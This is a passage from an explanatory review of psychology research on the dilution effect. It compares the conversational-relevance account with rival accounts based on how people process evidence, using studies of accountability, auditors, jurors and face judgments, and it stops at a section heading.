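Tetlock and Boettger proposed that accountability makes people think in more complex ways, which in turn makes irrelevant facts more influential. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which measures how much of the link between a cause and its effect remains after controlling for the proposed step in between. If complexity were the whole explanation, accountable and unaccountable people whose thoughts were equally complex should have made equally extreme predictions.

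Complexity was at most part of the explanation. Among participants who read irrelevant facts about Robert, the correlation between accountability and extremity was −.36, meaning that accountable people made milder predictions. After Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, it shrank to −.21. For David, it shrank from −.35 to −.23. Neither correlation was still statistically significant, but with only 40 people in each analysis, a real relationship of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

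In a second analysis, Tetlock and Boettger adjusted for complexity and tested whether accountability still increased dilution. It did for Robert, though less strongly. For David, the increase was no longer significant, though they considered it still substantial. They conclude that their data give "at most moderate support" to the idea that complexity explains the effect.

They also found that people whom they had promised confidentiality diluted their predictions by about 40%, and that those with simpler thoughts did so about as much as the rest. Complex thinking might therefore help explain why accountability makes dilution worse, but something else has to explain why dilution happens at all.

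Even the partial result does not establish that complex thinking caused milder predictions, because the researchers measured complexity but did not control it. Although participants wrote their thoughts before their predictions, some could have settled on a mild prediction while reading the description and then spent the five minutes writing thoughts to match.

### How cheerfulness became a bad sign

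The participants' thoughts show more clearly than the scores how they used the irrelevant facts. One participant took the fact that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial, and counted that against him too. A third reasoned that he must have plenty of energy because he sometimes played sports, and that this would help him. Tetlock and Boettger call this "interpretive overkill". They report that accountable participants were conspicuously determined to find some use for the irrelevant facts, and that this was most common among those with the most complex impressions.

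We would expect these thoughts from people who assume that everything in the description must matter. The thoughts also make general caution a less plausible explanation, since someone who only wants a safe answer has no need to theorize about cheerfulness. Selective caution remains possible. The participants who wrote these thoughts were expecting an interview and might have been preparing something to say about each fact.

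The examples don't explain why the irrelevant facts moved predictions towards the middle. For that to happen, participants had to treat cheerfulness as a bad sign when predicting the hard worker's grades, and some irrelevant fact as a good sign when predicting the idler's. The three examples show that people could interpret such facts either way, but Tetlock and Boettger do not say how often they did each, or which Robert the three participants were judging. A count would have shown whether people tended to find meanings that contradicted the diagnostic fact.

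If people dilute because they work the irrelevant facts into a story, facts that fit no story should have no effect. Tetlock and Boettger predicted this but did not test it. Their examples were violence in Burundi and methane storms on Jupiter, which no one could sensibly connect to Robert's grades. Fein and Hilton found that the purchase of a notebook diluted judgments very little, which is consistent with the prediction.

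### How far the result can be trusted

Each average came from only 20 people. If accountability made no difference to dilution, a gap as large as the one for Robert would appear by chance about 2 times in 100, and one as large as David's about 4 times in 100. This is moderate evidence, and the two results are not fully independent because the same 160 students judged both Robert and David. The claim that accountability doubles dilution is best treated as a rough estimate from a single experiment.

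Highhouse and colleagues' replication failed, so it is uncertain whether the grade task produces the basic effect that accountability is supposed to magnify. Tetlock and Mellers still cite the 1989 experiment in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* as evidence that accountability can make people easier to distract with weak evidence. But *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that earlier studies of auditors found no such effect on dilution.

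The wording of the interview announcement is a more specific problem. The researchers said they wanted to explore the types of information people use to form impressions. A participant who expects questions about that has a reason to use as much information as possible, or at least to have a view on each item. The announcement could therefore have led participants to use more information even if being answerable to someone had no effect. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge that participants may have thought the experimenter expected them to use all the evidence in preparation for the conversation.

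Other experiments avoided giving such a hint. In Tetlock and colleagues' study of political opinions, accountable participants expected to explain and justify their opinions to another student, and the researchers presented this as research on how people communicate their attitudes. Using that announcement with the descriptions of Robert and David would show whether accountability increases dilution when participants get no hint about using information.

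The comparison also had no neutral group. Half the participants expected an interview, and the other half received an unusually strong promise of anonymity. The extra dilution could mean that the interview made people try too hard, that anonymity made them quicker to settle on the obvious fact and skip the rest, or both. A third group told nothing about either would have helped to separate these explanations.

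The instructions warned participants that the information might not be useful, which gave them explicit permission to leave facts out. This counts against the idea that they felt obliged to use everything. They still diluted their predictions, and those who expected an interview diluted them most.

But the permission was weak, because the instructions did not say which facts might be useless or that the researchers had deliberately included useless ones. The advice to answer 3.0 or 6 when there was no useful information may also have affected answers. Someone who found most of the description useless might have partly followed that advice and moved their answer towards the middle. People expecting an interview probably read the instructions more carefully, so the advice, too, could have affected them more.

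The experiment cannot settle why irrelevant facts dilute judgments, because its results fit two explanations. Tetlock and Boettger allow that participants may have been responding reasonably to what they took to be a conversation with the researcher, in which case the interview would have strengthened the presumption that the details were relevant. Their main explanation, however, builds on Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley's 1981 proposal that people predict a student's grades by asking how closely he resembles a typical high or low achiever. Each additional detail about Robert makes him less like either type, and people who work harder to fit the details into their picture of him will see less resemblance. On that view, the details would weaken the prediction even if nobody had meant them to be relevant.

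## The rival account: the mind combines evidence badly, whoever supplies it

Under Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley's 1981 proposal, people who judge students by their resemblance to a type would do so even with a file they had found on a train, which nobody had chosen to show them. The rival account is a group of such proposals, which differ on what goes wrong. In all of them, irrelevant facts weaken a judgment because of how people process evidence, regardless of who mentioned the facts or why.

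The simplest proposal is that people make a separate prediction from each fact and average them, so a strong fact and a worthless one produce a prediction in between. Manoel's (2010) master's thesis, *The Dilution Effect*, describes another version, in which the weights people give to the facts always add up to 100%, so any fact with a weight above zero takes weight from the others.

### Resemblance to a type

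Manoel retells the 1981 paper's example of a man who might be a child abuser. Participants thought a man with a drinking problem fitted their picture of an abuser better than a man with a drinking problem who was also missing two fingers on his left hand. The missing fingers have no bearing on whether he is an abuser, but they are not part of the participants' picture of one.

Amos Tversky's 1977 theory of similarity explains how this could happen. He proposed that people judge how alike two things are by adding up the features they share and subtracting the features that only one of them has. Noticeable features count for more. For a person and a type, the rule is roughly:

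similarity = shared features − features only the person has − features only the type has

Suppose, using invented weights, that the Robert who studies 3 hours a week scores 1 point because his short hours match the picture of a failing student. That picture does not include tennis, honesty, cheerfulness or short relationships. If each of these details subtracts 0.1, his score falls to 0.6. The picture also has features that the description doesn't mention, such as skipping lectures, but they subtract the same amount whether or not the four details are included. Someone who bases the prediction on this score will therefore expect less dreadful grades from Robert after reading the details.

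The same four facts make the Robert who studies 31 hours less like a typical high achiever, so his predicted grades fall. Resemblance therefore explains why irrelevant facts pull both high and low predictions towards the middle, which the presumption of relevance does not explain by itself.

People make the mistake of comparing Robert with only one type. Suppose 1 in 20 failing students and 1 in 20 successful students play tennis a few times a month. The likelihood ratio is 1, so tennis should not change anyone's mind. But someone who asks only how well Robert fits the failing type will notice a poor fit, because tennis is unusual among failing students, and will miss that it is equally unusual among successful ones.

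Fein and Hilton's notebook example is hard to explain this way. Buying a notebook before the first day of class is not part of the usual picture of a health-conscious person, so it should reduce the resemblance, but facts like it diluted judgments very little. Tversky's rule can fit this result if people give the notebook almost no weight. Researchers would then have to measure the weights separately, because the rule can fit almost any result if they choose the weights afterwards.

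### When a useless fact strengthens a judgment

Peters and Rothbart made the resemblance idea easier to test. They concluded from two experiments that an irrelevant fact changes a prediction by changing how well the person being judged seems to fit a category, so the fact's effect depends on how typical it is of that category.

Three invented details illustrate what this implies for the 1981 shock experiment, in which participants guessed that an engineering student could stand a stronger shock than a music student. If people learn that the engineering student writes poetry, he seems less like an engineer, and they should lower their guess. If they learn that he repairs old radios, he seems more like one, and they should raise it, although repairing radios has nothing to do with pain. If they learn that he has brown hair, which is no more or less typical of engineers than of anyone else,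 their guess should stay the same.

Peters and Rothbart report that irrelevant facts can weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical the facts are. In their view, Nisbett and his colleagues found dilution because the facts they chose made their students less typical. Simple averaging has trouble explaining why a prediction would get stronger, since averaging a strong fact with an irrelevant one should never produce a stronger judgment than the strong fact alone.

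The conversational account can explain a strengthening effect, but less neatly. A listener might suppose that the researcher mentioned the radios to stress that the student is a real engineer. Predicting this requires guessing how listeners will interpret each remark. The rival account's predictions depend on how typical each fact is, which a researcher can measure by asking a separate group before the experiment begins.

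A reasonable objection is that typical facts may be of some use. If the engineering students who best fit the type really are tougher than the others, then repairing radios is weak evidence of toughness. A pretest that gives people this fact without the engineering degree would miss this, because the fact is informative only when combined with the degree.

Advertisers hope that useless facts will strengthen judgments. Manoel describes how Alberto Culver sold a shampoo with the slogan "We put silk in a bottle", although a company spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. In Manoel's online experiment, 60 people judged snowboarding and body-care products. Among people who knew little about the products, vague irrelevant claims could improve a product's standing, while concrete irrelevant details weakened belief in it. Neither affected people who knew the products well. This was a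 small student project, but its results are consistent with Peters and Rothbart's conclusion that irrelevant information does not always dilute judgments.

Typicality might also explain why Highhouse and colleagues found no dilution in the grade task. The facts they added may have been typical enough of that type of student not to dilute judgments. Checking this would require typicality ratings of those facts.

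### Looking only for confirmation

Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, studied people who wanted to know whether a product would deliver a particular benefit. Their explanation concerns what people look for as they read. Imagine a shopper who wants a toothpaste that prevents cavities:

1. She reads that the toothpaste contains fluoride, which suggests that it prevents cavities. She counts this as confirming.
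2. She reads that the tube stands upright, and asks whether this also suggests that the toothpaste prevents cavities. It doesn't.
3. She therefore counts the tube as "not confirming", which is also how she would count real evidence against the toothpaste.
4. She now has one confirming fact and one that failed to confirm, so she becomes less sure.

Her mistake is at the third step. An upright tube is not evidence for or against the toothpaste preventing cavities. As with resemblance, she considered how the evidence fits one possibility and ignored how it fits the other.

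Meyvis and Janiszewski found that irrelevant information continued to weaken people's beliefs even after they had acknowledged that it was irrelevant. This counts against the simplest conversational account, in which people use a fact because they have concluded that it must matter. Meyvis and Janiszewski also found that dilution depended on whether people had the desired benefit in mind when they processed the information. If the mere presence of extra facts caused dilution, people's purpose in reading them should have made no difference.

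Neither finding rules out the conversational account. Most participants in Miller and colleagues' essay study also used information that they had acknowledged to be nearly worthless. People may call a fact irrelevant when asked and still treat it as something the speaker wanted them to consider. The importance of having the benefit in mind also fits the idea that a question shapes what a remark means, since people can't hear a remark as an answer to a question they don't yet know.

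The confirming search also does not easily explain dilution in both directions. It can explain why irrelevant facts would raise the idle Robert's predicted grades only if people are testing the idea that he will do badly, which is plausible because his study hours suggest it. But a shopper who learns that a toothpaste contains no fluoride still wants to know whether it prevents cavities. Learning that the tube stands upright does not confirm this, so her low opinion should stay the same or fall further. If irrelevant facts raised her opinion instead, something other than a search for the benefit would have to be responsible.

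### Filling in what is missing

In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) found that participants were fairly accurate when they judged diagnostic and nondiagnostic evidence together, but overestimated the strength of diagnostic evidence when they had it alone. Their five experiments used a task with objectively correct answers, so they could check each judgment instead of only comparing one with another. The explanations so far assume the opposite, that the judgment from the diagnostic fact alone is sound and the irrelevant fact makes it worse.

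In an earlier paper from the same group, Sanborn and colleagues found this pattern with simple perceptual stimuli. They asked participants to judge likelihood ratios directly, and suggested that people infer the features they cannot see.

An invented example shows how such inferences could produce the effect. Suppose objects of type A and type B vary in colour and shape. One object's colour is four times as common among A's as among B's, and its shape is equally common in both. If the two types were equally likely at the start, a person who sees both features should put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of A, and in this example the person does so.

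If the shape is hidden, the right answer is still 4 to 1, because the shape could be anything. But the person assumes that an object with an A-like colour probably has an A-like shape too, counts the imagined shape as further evidence, and answers 6 to 1. When the person can see the useless shape, they correctly answer 4 to 1. A researcher who compares the two answers will find that the shape "diluted" the judgment, even though the error was in the answer given when the shape was hidden.

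Something similar might happen with Robert. People who know only that he studies 31 hours a week may imagine a model student, with good notes and a love of his subject. When they learn about his tennis and his short relationships, they picture someone more ordinary. If so, the exaggerated prediction is the one they make before they read the irrelevant facts.

The step from shapes to students is large, however. The neutral shape takes the place of the missing evidence, so people have nothing left to imagine. But people who know that Robert plays tennis still don't know whether he enjoys his courses, so they can still imagine an answer. For the explanation to work, an irrelevant fact would have to stop people from imagining missing facts even when it concerns something else.

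It also doesn't explain Shanteau's bead experiment. Participants in that experiment underestimated the diagnostic evidence on its own, and adding worthless evidence moved their estimates further from the correct answer. Sanborn and colleagues' participants overestimated the diagnostic evidence, and adding worthless evidence made their estimates more accurate. The name "dilution effect" may therefore cover at least two different errors.

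If people do fill in missing evidence, conversational norms could be part of the reason. A listener who expects speakers to give as much information as the question needs might, when given a single fact, infer that it is enough for a firm answer. Sanborn and colleagues' explanation does not require this, since it concerns what people infer about the object, not the speaker.

### Beads and faces

If dilution comes from how people process evidence, it should appear even when no speaker has chosen what to say. Drawing beads from a box comes close to this condition, because chance selects the beads. Hotaling and colleagues treat Shanteau's result as a sign of averaging. *Inferences based on nondiagnostic information* (Troutman and Shanteau, 1977) belongs to the same line of research.

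The falling estimates make sense if participants followed the proportion of white beads, which was 100% after two beads, 75% after four and 67% after six. But the correct answer depends on the difference between the numbers of white and red beads, which was two each time. Following the proportion instead is an error in using evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

A defender of the conversational account can still object that the experimenter asked for a new estimate after every pair of beads. In ordinary conversation, people who are asked the same question again may suppose that their last answer needs changing. Asking each person only once, after two, four or six beads, would remove this cue.

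The experiment by Hotaling and colleagues is further removed from conversation. Nineteen students at Indiana University looked at photographs of two men, the heads of the Jones and Smith families, and decided which of them a third face resembled more. The researchers made each test face by blending the two photographs, varying the top and bottom halves separately. A half with a lot of Jones was strong evidence for Jones, and one with only slightly more Jones than Smith was weak evidence. They set the levels for each student individually, so that "weak" and "strong" meant much the same for everyone.

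The researchers showed students some faces normally and others with one half shifted sideways. They expected the shift to make students judge the halves separately and then combine them deliberately. They compared accuracy on each whole face with accuracy on its stronger half alone. If students used both halves well, the whole face should never have been harder to judge than that half.

Students were on average 1.4 percentage points more accurate with normal faces than with the stronger half alone, but 1.9 points less accurate with split faces. The loss was clear when a split face combined a strong half with a weak one, the case most like an ordinary dilution experiment. In normal faces, combining two weak halves improved accuracy.

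Hotaling and colleagues explain the results with a model in which the mind takes many small samples of evidence and steps towards "Jones" or "Smith" after each one, until it reaches a threshold. Suppose a sample from the weak half points the right way with probability 0.55 and a sample from the strong half with probability 0.75. Someone who samples both halves equally often steps the right way with probability 0.65, the average, and so does worse than someone who samples only the strong half. Someone who combined the halves properly, by multiplying the odds, would reach about 0.79 (the paper gives 0.81).

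The model fitted best when students combined the halves properly in about 30% of their samples from normal faces and in none of their samples from split ones. It could not produce dilution if students always combined the halves properly, or the gains from normal faces if they never did.

This is good evidence for the rival account because the presumption of relevance would have been correct here. The researchers told students to treat the halves as parts of a single face, and both halves did point to the right family. Students who followed this instruction had good reason to use the weak half, and using it well would have improved their answers. The loss must therefore have come from how they combined the evidence, or from the strangeness of a split face, not from a mistaken belief that worthless evidence mattered.

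The study is a weaker guide to the size of the problem. Accuracy fell by around two percentage points, and nothing in the face experiment suggests an effect as large as the one Tetlock and Boettger found, although accuracy and extremity are different measures and allow only a rough comparison. The researchers also chose to compare strong and weak split halves after the fact, and the added evidence was weak rather than irrelevant.

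Students did slightly worse, relative to the stronger half, when they took longer to answer. That would fit the idea that deliberately combining the evidence causes the trouble, but the difference was tiny and people may simply take longer over difficult faces. Hotaling and colleagues consider their evidence about deliberate and automatic processing indirect.

### Auditors and their clients

An audit offers a test outside the laboratory. Auditors examine a company's accounts and judge, among other things, the risk of fraud. They collect a lot of information that no psychologist has selected, and much of it is useless for any particular judgment.

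Waller and Zimbelman (2003), in *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, used archival data to extend the study of dilution from the laboratory to the field. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, relies on their work to argue against the conversational account. As Madsen and colleagues quote him, Kemmelmeier points out that nondiagnostic information often has no identifiable source, and that auditors must even consider that a client may be deceiving them. He argues that if dilution still occurs, it can hardly depend on trust in a cooperative speaker.

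The point about deception is weaker than it looks, because an auditor who suspects a client of lying doubts the information but may still think the client mentioned it for a reason. An irrelevant remark could even seem more significant from a suspect client than from a trusted one. The archival approach also makes it harder to be sure that an irrelevant fact, and not some other feature of the audit, changed the judgment, because researchers who work from old records cannot randomly decide which auditors see the fact.

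Experiments with auditors solve that problem, but the researcher is again a speaker who supplies the information. Eilifsen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors' judgments using a frequency response mode*, credit Hackenbrack with showing in 1992 that auditors are prone to dilution. For a dissertation, Perry (2015) gave an online questionnaire to 149 auditors and other accounting professionals. Irrelevant information about a client again shifted judgments in both directions, lowering risk assessments that would otherwise have been high and raising those that would have been low. Professional training evidently doesn't guarantee protection against the effect.

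Experience may help, however. Manoel describes a 1999 study by Shelton in which auditors with at least three years in the job seemed immune to irrelevant financial information, while newer auditors were not. On the rival account, experienced auditors have a better idea of what a risky company looks like, so they give other features no weight. The conversational account can reply that experienced auditors are more willing to overrule whoever put the information in front of them. (Other audit experiments vary whether auditors must justify their judgments, which is a separate question.)

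### A murder case with an irrelevant witness

Madsen and colleagues tried to test the conversational account by presenting information so that it would not seem to come from the researcher. They used a simplified version of a real case in Paris, in which a homeless man called Tommy died after a fall and a man called Siem was accused of assaulting him. Participants read the background as if they were jurors and estimated the probability that Siem had committed the assault, then read further statements and estimated it again.

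The incriminating statement was that Siem had quarrelled with Tommy about drugs and threatened him several times. The irrelevant one was that Siem took long strides and liked to wear funny, brightly coloured clothes. Some participants read these statements as information "added to the initial enquiry", with no named source. For others, the incriminating statement came from Mrs Lanavan, a trusted 55-year-old social worker, and the irrelevant one came from Ms Harry, a drug user with a serious personality disorder.

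Madsen and colleagues recruited 200 people online and dropped 15 who finished too quickly to have read the case properly. The table gives the average estimates on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source | What participants read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None named | Incriminating statement | 60.7 | 69.9 | +9.3 |
| None named | Incriminating and irrelevant statements | 64.4 | 69.2 | +4.8 |
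| Witnesses | Incriminating statement | 59.0 | 66.3 | +7.4 |
| Witnesses | Incriminating and irrelevant statements | 62.7 | 61.3 | −1.4 |

Belief in Siem's guilt rose less when people also read about his walk and his clothes. Across both kinds of source, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution has no conversational basis, because it appeared even when the experimenter was not the source.

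The figures do not support so firm a conclusion. With no named source, the two groups ended at almost the same place, 69.9 and 69.2. They moved by different amounts largely because they started at different places, before either group had read any of the added statements. Judging from the published averages and test results, the gap between the two changes was about 4.4 points, with a standard error of about 4, so it could easily be chance. With witnesses, the gap was about 8.7 points with a similar standard error, which is harder to dismiss. The study's clearest evidence of dilution therefore comes from the version in which an unreliable person delivered the irrelevant statement.

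Both versions still gave people a reason to presume relevance. If investigators add a statement to an enquiry, they presumably think it worth adding. Lawyers call witnesses to establish something, so a juror might reasonably wonder why someone chose Ms Harry. The irrelevant statement also always came second, and Krosnick and his colleagues found that listeners take a remark in that position to be important.

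In a second study, Madsen and colleagues asked another 100 people to estimate how convinced a jury would be, first by the incriminating statement alone and then by both statements. When the social worker gave the incriminating statement, the average estimate was 71.6, and it fell significantly, to 63.8, when Ms Harry's irrelevant statement was added. When the witnesses exchanged statements, so that Ms Harry made the accusation and the social worker described Siem's clothes, the average was 56.1 for the accusation alone and 58.6 for both, which was not a significant difference.

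Madsen and colleagues conclude from this that a reliable source prevents dilution, but the exchange changed both witnesses at once. When Ms Harry made the accusation, it did not persuade participants on average. Their own estimate of the probability of guilt was 64.2 before they read it, and they thought a jury would put it lower afterwards. There was therefore no strong evidence for an irrelevant statement to dilute. The study did not include the natural comparison, a reliable accuser followed by a reliable but irrelevant witness.

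The study also measured what people think will sway a jury, not what sways the people themselves. Every participant judged the case both with and without the irrelevant statement, which drew attention to the difference. Of the 30 who wrote comments on the version with the reliable accuser, 11 thought Ms Harry's testimony would make no difference and 13 thought it would. One suggested that "maybe the prosecution loses some credibility" by calling a witness with nothing substantial to contribute.

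That participant was reasoning about why a speaker had offered a piece of evidence. A prosecutor with a strong case would not need a witness who talks about bright clothes, so calling one suggests that the case is weak. This inference would lower belief in guilt without any failure to combine evidence. At least when the speaker is trying to persuade, it also explains which way judgments move, which the presumption of relevance does not. When a witness supplies the irrelevant fact instead of the researcher, there is still a speaker, and people have new reasons to question that speaker's motives. A sharper test would keep the facts the same and tell some participants that nobody had selected those facts for relevance.

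## What happens when relevance is no longer guaranteed

If people dilute their judgments because they assume every fact they hear is relevant, they should stop once a researcher tells them that some of the facts may not be. The rival account predicts no change, because it holds that a skiing injury makes David seem less like a typical child abuser whether a psychologist mentioned it or a computer picked it at random from his file.

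The conversational prediction needs a reason why presuming relevance would push judgments towards the middle. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on how people explain things, offers the explanation that people assume a fact is relevant, notice that it does not support a firm prediction, and so make a milder one. Madsen and colleagues raise another possibility, that people treat the fact as informative in some way they have not worked out. This makes the whole description harder to interpret, and people who are less sure what they have read should change their minds less. Both explanations apply to the hard-working Robert and the idle one, and neither gives people a reason to dilute their judgments once they stop expecting every fact to matter.

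Researchers have tried to remove the presumption of relevance in two ways. Some warn participants that part of the information may be irrelevant. Others say that the facts were selected at random, as Schwarz and colleagues did with the computer printout about Hans K. A warning is close to an instruction to look for facts to ignore, and participants may follow it just to please the researcher. Random selection gives no such hint, but participants may assume a random sample of facts is fair and trust it more, as the students in the statistics version of the Hans K. experiment may have done.

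In 1989, Tetlock and Boettger gave all their participants a mild warning, but it did not stop them from diluting. Since there was no unwarned group, we don't know how much participants would have diluted without it.

### Random facts and accountable people

Philip Tetlock returned to the question with Jennifer Lerner and Richard Boettger in *The dilution effect: Judgmental bias, conversational convention, or a bit of both?* (1996). They varied both accountability and whether conversational norms applied. To remove the norms, they told one group of participants that the facts were selected at random from the person's history. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the dilution effect then disappeared.

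That is what the conversational account predicts, and explanations based on resemblance or averaging have trouble with it. How much trouble depends on who stopped diluting. Varying two things at once gives four combinations, and the accounts make different predictions for them:

| Accountable? | What people believe about the facts | Conversational account | Rival account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Someone chose them | Dilution | Dilution |
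| No | Chance chose them | None | Dilution |
| Yes | Someone chose them | More dilution | More dilution, if people work harder to fit the facts together |
| Yes | Chance chose them | None | More dilution, for the same reason |

The best test uses people who are not accountable and who believe the facts were selected at random. They have no interviewer to satisfy and no reason to think anyone considered the facts important. If irrelevant facts still dilute their judgments, the basic effect does not depend on people presuming that the facts are relevant. Conversational norms might then explain only why accountability makes dilution worse, and the answer to the question in the paper's title would be "a bit of both".

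The survey gives a single result for accountable and unaccountable people combined, which can hide a large difference between the two groups. In the 1989 figures for David, irrelevant facts reduced extremity by 2.10 points among accountable people and by 0.90 among people promised confidentiality. If random selection eliminated this effect among the accountable people and did nothing for the others, the reductions would be 0 and 0.90, an average of 0.45.

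Whether researchers would notice an average loss of 0.45 depends on how much individual answers vary. The significance tests from 1989 imply a standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, of roughly 1.3 points. With 20 people in each group, as in 1989, chance alone would produce an average difference of at least 0.45 about one time in eight. So researchers would normally report that they had found no dilution, even though half of their participants were diluting as much as ever.

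There is some reason to suspect such a pattern. People who expect an interview probably read instructions more carefully. In Mercier's view, random selection also gives people an excuse to ignore useless facts, and those who expect an interview have more use for that excuse.

The survey's brief summary also calls for some caution. It calls the student in the 1989 experiment David, but David was the psychotherapy patient. It says Tetlock and Boettger thought participants diluted because they presumed relevance, but they allowed for this as a possibility and it was not their main explanation. It also treats the 1996 result as further evidence for the dilution effect, although the result bears on what causes the effect. The reported disappearance may still be real, but it would be rash to rest the conversational account on it.

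### Do good conversationalists dilute more?

Researchers can also test the account without warning anyone, because people differ in how readily they look for the point of a remark. If the presumption of relevance causes dilution, people who are especially keen to find relevance should show more of it.

Slugoski and Wilson (1998), in *Contribution of conversation skills to the production of judgmental errors*, gave people six tasks that commonly produce biased answers. The tasks covered dilution, the neglect of base rates, the conjunction fallacy, the primacy effect, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the underuse of consensus information (overlooking how most people behave when explaining what one person did). Slugoski and Wilson measured conversational skill with a method Clarke introduced in 1975, in which people put the scrambled lines of a conversation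 back in order. The method gave separate scores for seeking relevance and for responsiveness.

Slugoski and Wilson combined the two scores into a measure they call "pragmatic competence", which predicted biased answers on two separate subsets of the tasks. They conclude that biased judgments come at least partly from what participants expect of a cooperative experimenter, and add that some of these expectations are unreasonable.

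This finding gives the conversational account of dilution only modest, indirect support. People who are good at reconstructing conversations probably differ from others in vocabulary, education and patience with psychological tests, any of which could affect their answers. A link across a group of tasks is also weak evidence about any one of them.

### Sorting the facts and throwing them away

People who have just labelled a fact as useless can hardly still presume that it is relevant. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, used this idea in three experiments with a total of 259 participants. When he explicitly told participants to distinguish diagnostic from nondiagnostic information, their judgments were diluted as before. Dilution disappeared only when participants actively removed the nondiagnostic information before making a judgment.

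Kemmelmeier takes this as evidence for a perceptual explanation and against the conversational one. While Robert's tennis stays in the description, it is part of people's impression of him and makes him seem less like a typical hard worker, whether or not they have labeled it irrelevant. Once they remove it, their impression returns to what it was. The result also agrees with Meyvis and Janiszewski, who found that dilution persisted after people acknowledged that the information was irrelevant.

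The sorting result also weakens Mercier's view. People who have sorted the facts by relevance at a researcher's request have an excellent reason to ignore the irrelevant ones, since they were asked to identify them and did. If people used irrelevant facts only because they lacked an excuse to leave them out, sorting should have made them rely on those facts less.

A supporter of the conversational account can reply that asking people to sort the facts sends a mixed message. The request implies that some facts are useless, but it also makes people study each one closely, and they may wonder why a researcher wants them to spend time on Robert's love life. The researcher asked them to tell the facts apart but didn't ask them to disregard any. Removing a fact leaves no doubt about whether the researcher still wants them to use it.

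The success of removal also does little to distinguish the accounts. After people remove the irrelevant facts, they are left with much the same description as people who read only the diagnostic ones, and nearly every account predicts similar answers from the two groups. A better test is whether a rejected fact must also be hidden. If people stop diluting after crossing out a fact they can still read, the cause is their decision to exclude it. If they stop only when they can no longer see the fact, its presence in the description matters more than what they think of it.

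The sample size also limits the conclusion about sorting. The three experiments had 259 participants in total, or about 86 each if they were divided evenly. Experiments of that size can easily miss a moderate reduction in dilution, although they would be more likely to detect it if sorting had completely removed a large effect.

### A warning before a sales scenario

The best-known experiment supporting the conversational account appears in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*. Igou and Bless gave participants a sales scenario with either positive or negative information about a product. Positive information led to more favourable judgments, but this difference shrank when Igou and Bless added nondiagnostic facts. Half of the participants had learned before the scenario that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. Igou and Bless did not observe a dilution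 effect in this group.

This warning closely resembles the one in the 1989 experiment, where even people promised confidentiality diluted their predictions by about 40%. In the sales scenario, a similar notice seems to have eliminated the effect.

Several things could explain the contrast. People may find it easier to set aside a useless fact about a product than one about a person, since almost anything about a person might reveal character. Tetlock and Boettger's participants might have diluted even more if they had not been warned. The warning might have led the 2005 participants to do what they thought the researchers wanted, without changing what they presumed about relevance. Or dilution may have disappeared in one of these small literatures by chance.

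Chance is a serious candidate, because the disappearance of an effect is easy to misread. Suppose that irrelevant facts cost unwarned people 1.0 point of extremity and warned people 0.6, and that each figure has a standard error (its likely sampling error) of 0.45. The first loss is statistically significant and the second is not. It would be tempting to conclude that the warning removed the effect. But the test that matters compares the two losses:

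1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, with a standard error of √(0.45² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.64

Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.4. The figures are invented, but any claim that a warning removes dilution has to pass this test. Finding significant dilution in one group and not in the other is not enough.

### The 2007 exchange

Two years later, Kemmelmeier reanalysed the 2005 data from the sales experiment in the journal that had published it, the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology*. He concluded that the data gave the conversational explanation "only weak, if any, support". He also ran a new experiment with 224 people, which produced no evidence for that explanation. After combining the available studies in a meta-analysis, he again concluded that dilution occurs whether or not conversational norms are at work.

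An experiment with 224 people is large for this literature, but its negative result is much stronger evidence against a large conversational effect than against a modest one. Suppose the participants were divided evenly into four groups, with and without irrelevant facts and with and without the presumption of relevance, and that their answers varied as much as the answers about David did. If the irrelevant facts caused a loss of 0.90 points, as in 1989, and removing the presumption eliminated that loss, the experiment would have about a 74% chance of detecting the change. If the true loss were half that size, the chance would fall to about 25%.

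The meta-analysis helps with this problem by pooling people from many studies, but by 2007 only a handful of experiments had deliberately varied the presumption of relevance. Comparisons between other studies cannot isolate the presumption's effect, because those studies also differ in their tasks, participants and facts.

#### The need for structure

In Kemmelmeier's experiment, the dilution effect appeared only among people with a high personal need for structure, a trait that psychologists measure by questionnaire. Such people like life to be orderly and predictable, and they are uncomfortable in ambiguous situations.

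He regards this as support for a social-perceptual explanation, one based on how people form an impression of whatever they are judging. People who want a clear structure tend to sort others into simple categories. They should therefore pay particular attention to how well someone fits a category, and lose confidence in a prediction when irrelevant details weaken the fit. This effect should be smaller in people who care less about clear categories, because they rely less on the fit.

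The idea is plausible, but it fits poorly with the 1989 results, in which people who read irrelevant facts tended to make milder predictions the more complex their thoughts were. People with a strong need for structure usually like simple pictures, so one would expect them to write simpler thoughts. People may dilute for different reasons, some because the details spoil a simple picture and others because they work the details into an elaborate one. Tetlock and Boettger found that, among people promised confidentiality, those with simple thoughts diluted about as much as those with complex ones, which is consistent with both explanations.

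Kemmelmeier's result also depends on splitting one sample by a personality trait. Effects found in only part of a sample often fail to replicate, because each part is smaller than the whole and researchers could split the sample by many different traits. If the result does hold, samples with different proportions of people high in need for structure would show different amounts of dilution even with identical materials, which might explain some of the failures to find the effect.

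#### Dilution outside the laboratory

His remaining argument was that auditors show dilution even though no psychologist has chosen their evidence. Even if one accepts the evidence from auditing, it shows only that dilution can happen without a presumption of relevance. The presumption could still contribute when a psychologist hands a participant a typed description.

Igou and Bless claimed only that dilution results "in part" from the rules of everyday communication, so evidence of dilution where those rules do not apply is compatible with their claim. To contradict it, Kemmelmeier needs to show that dilution is just as strong when the rules do not apply as when they do. His experiment tests this directly, but his argument from auditing does not.

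#### Igou's reply

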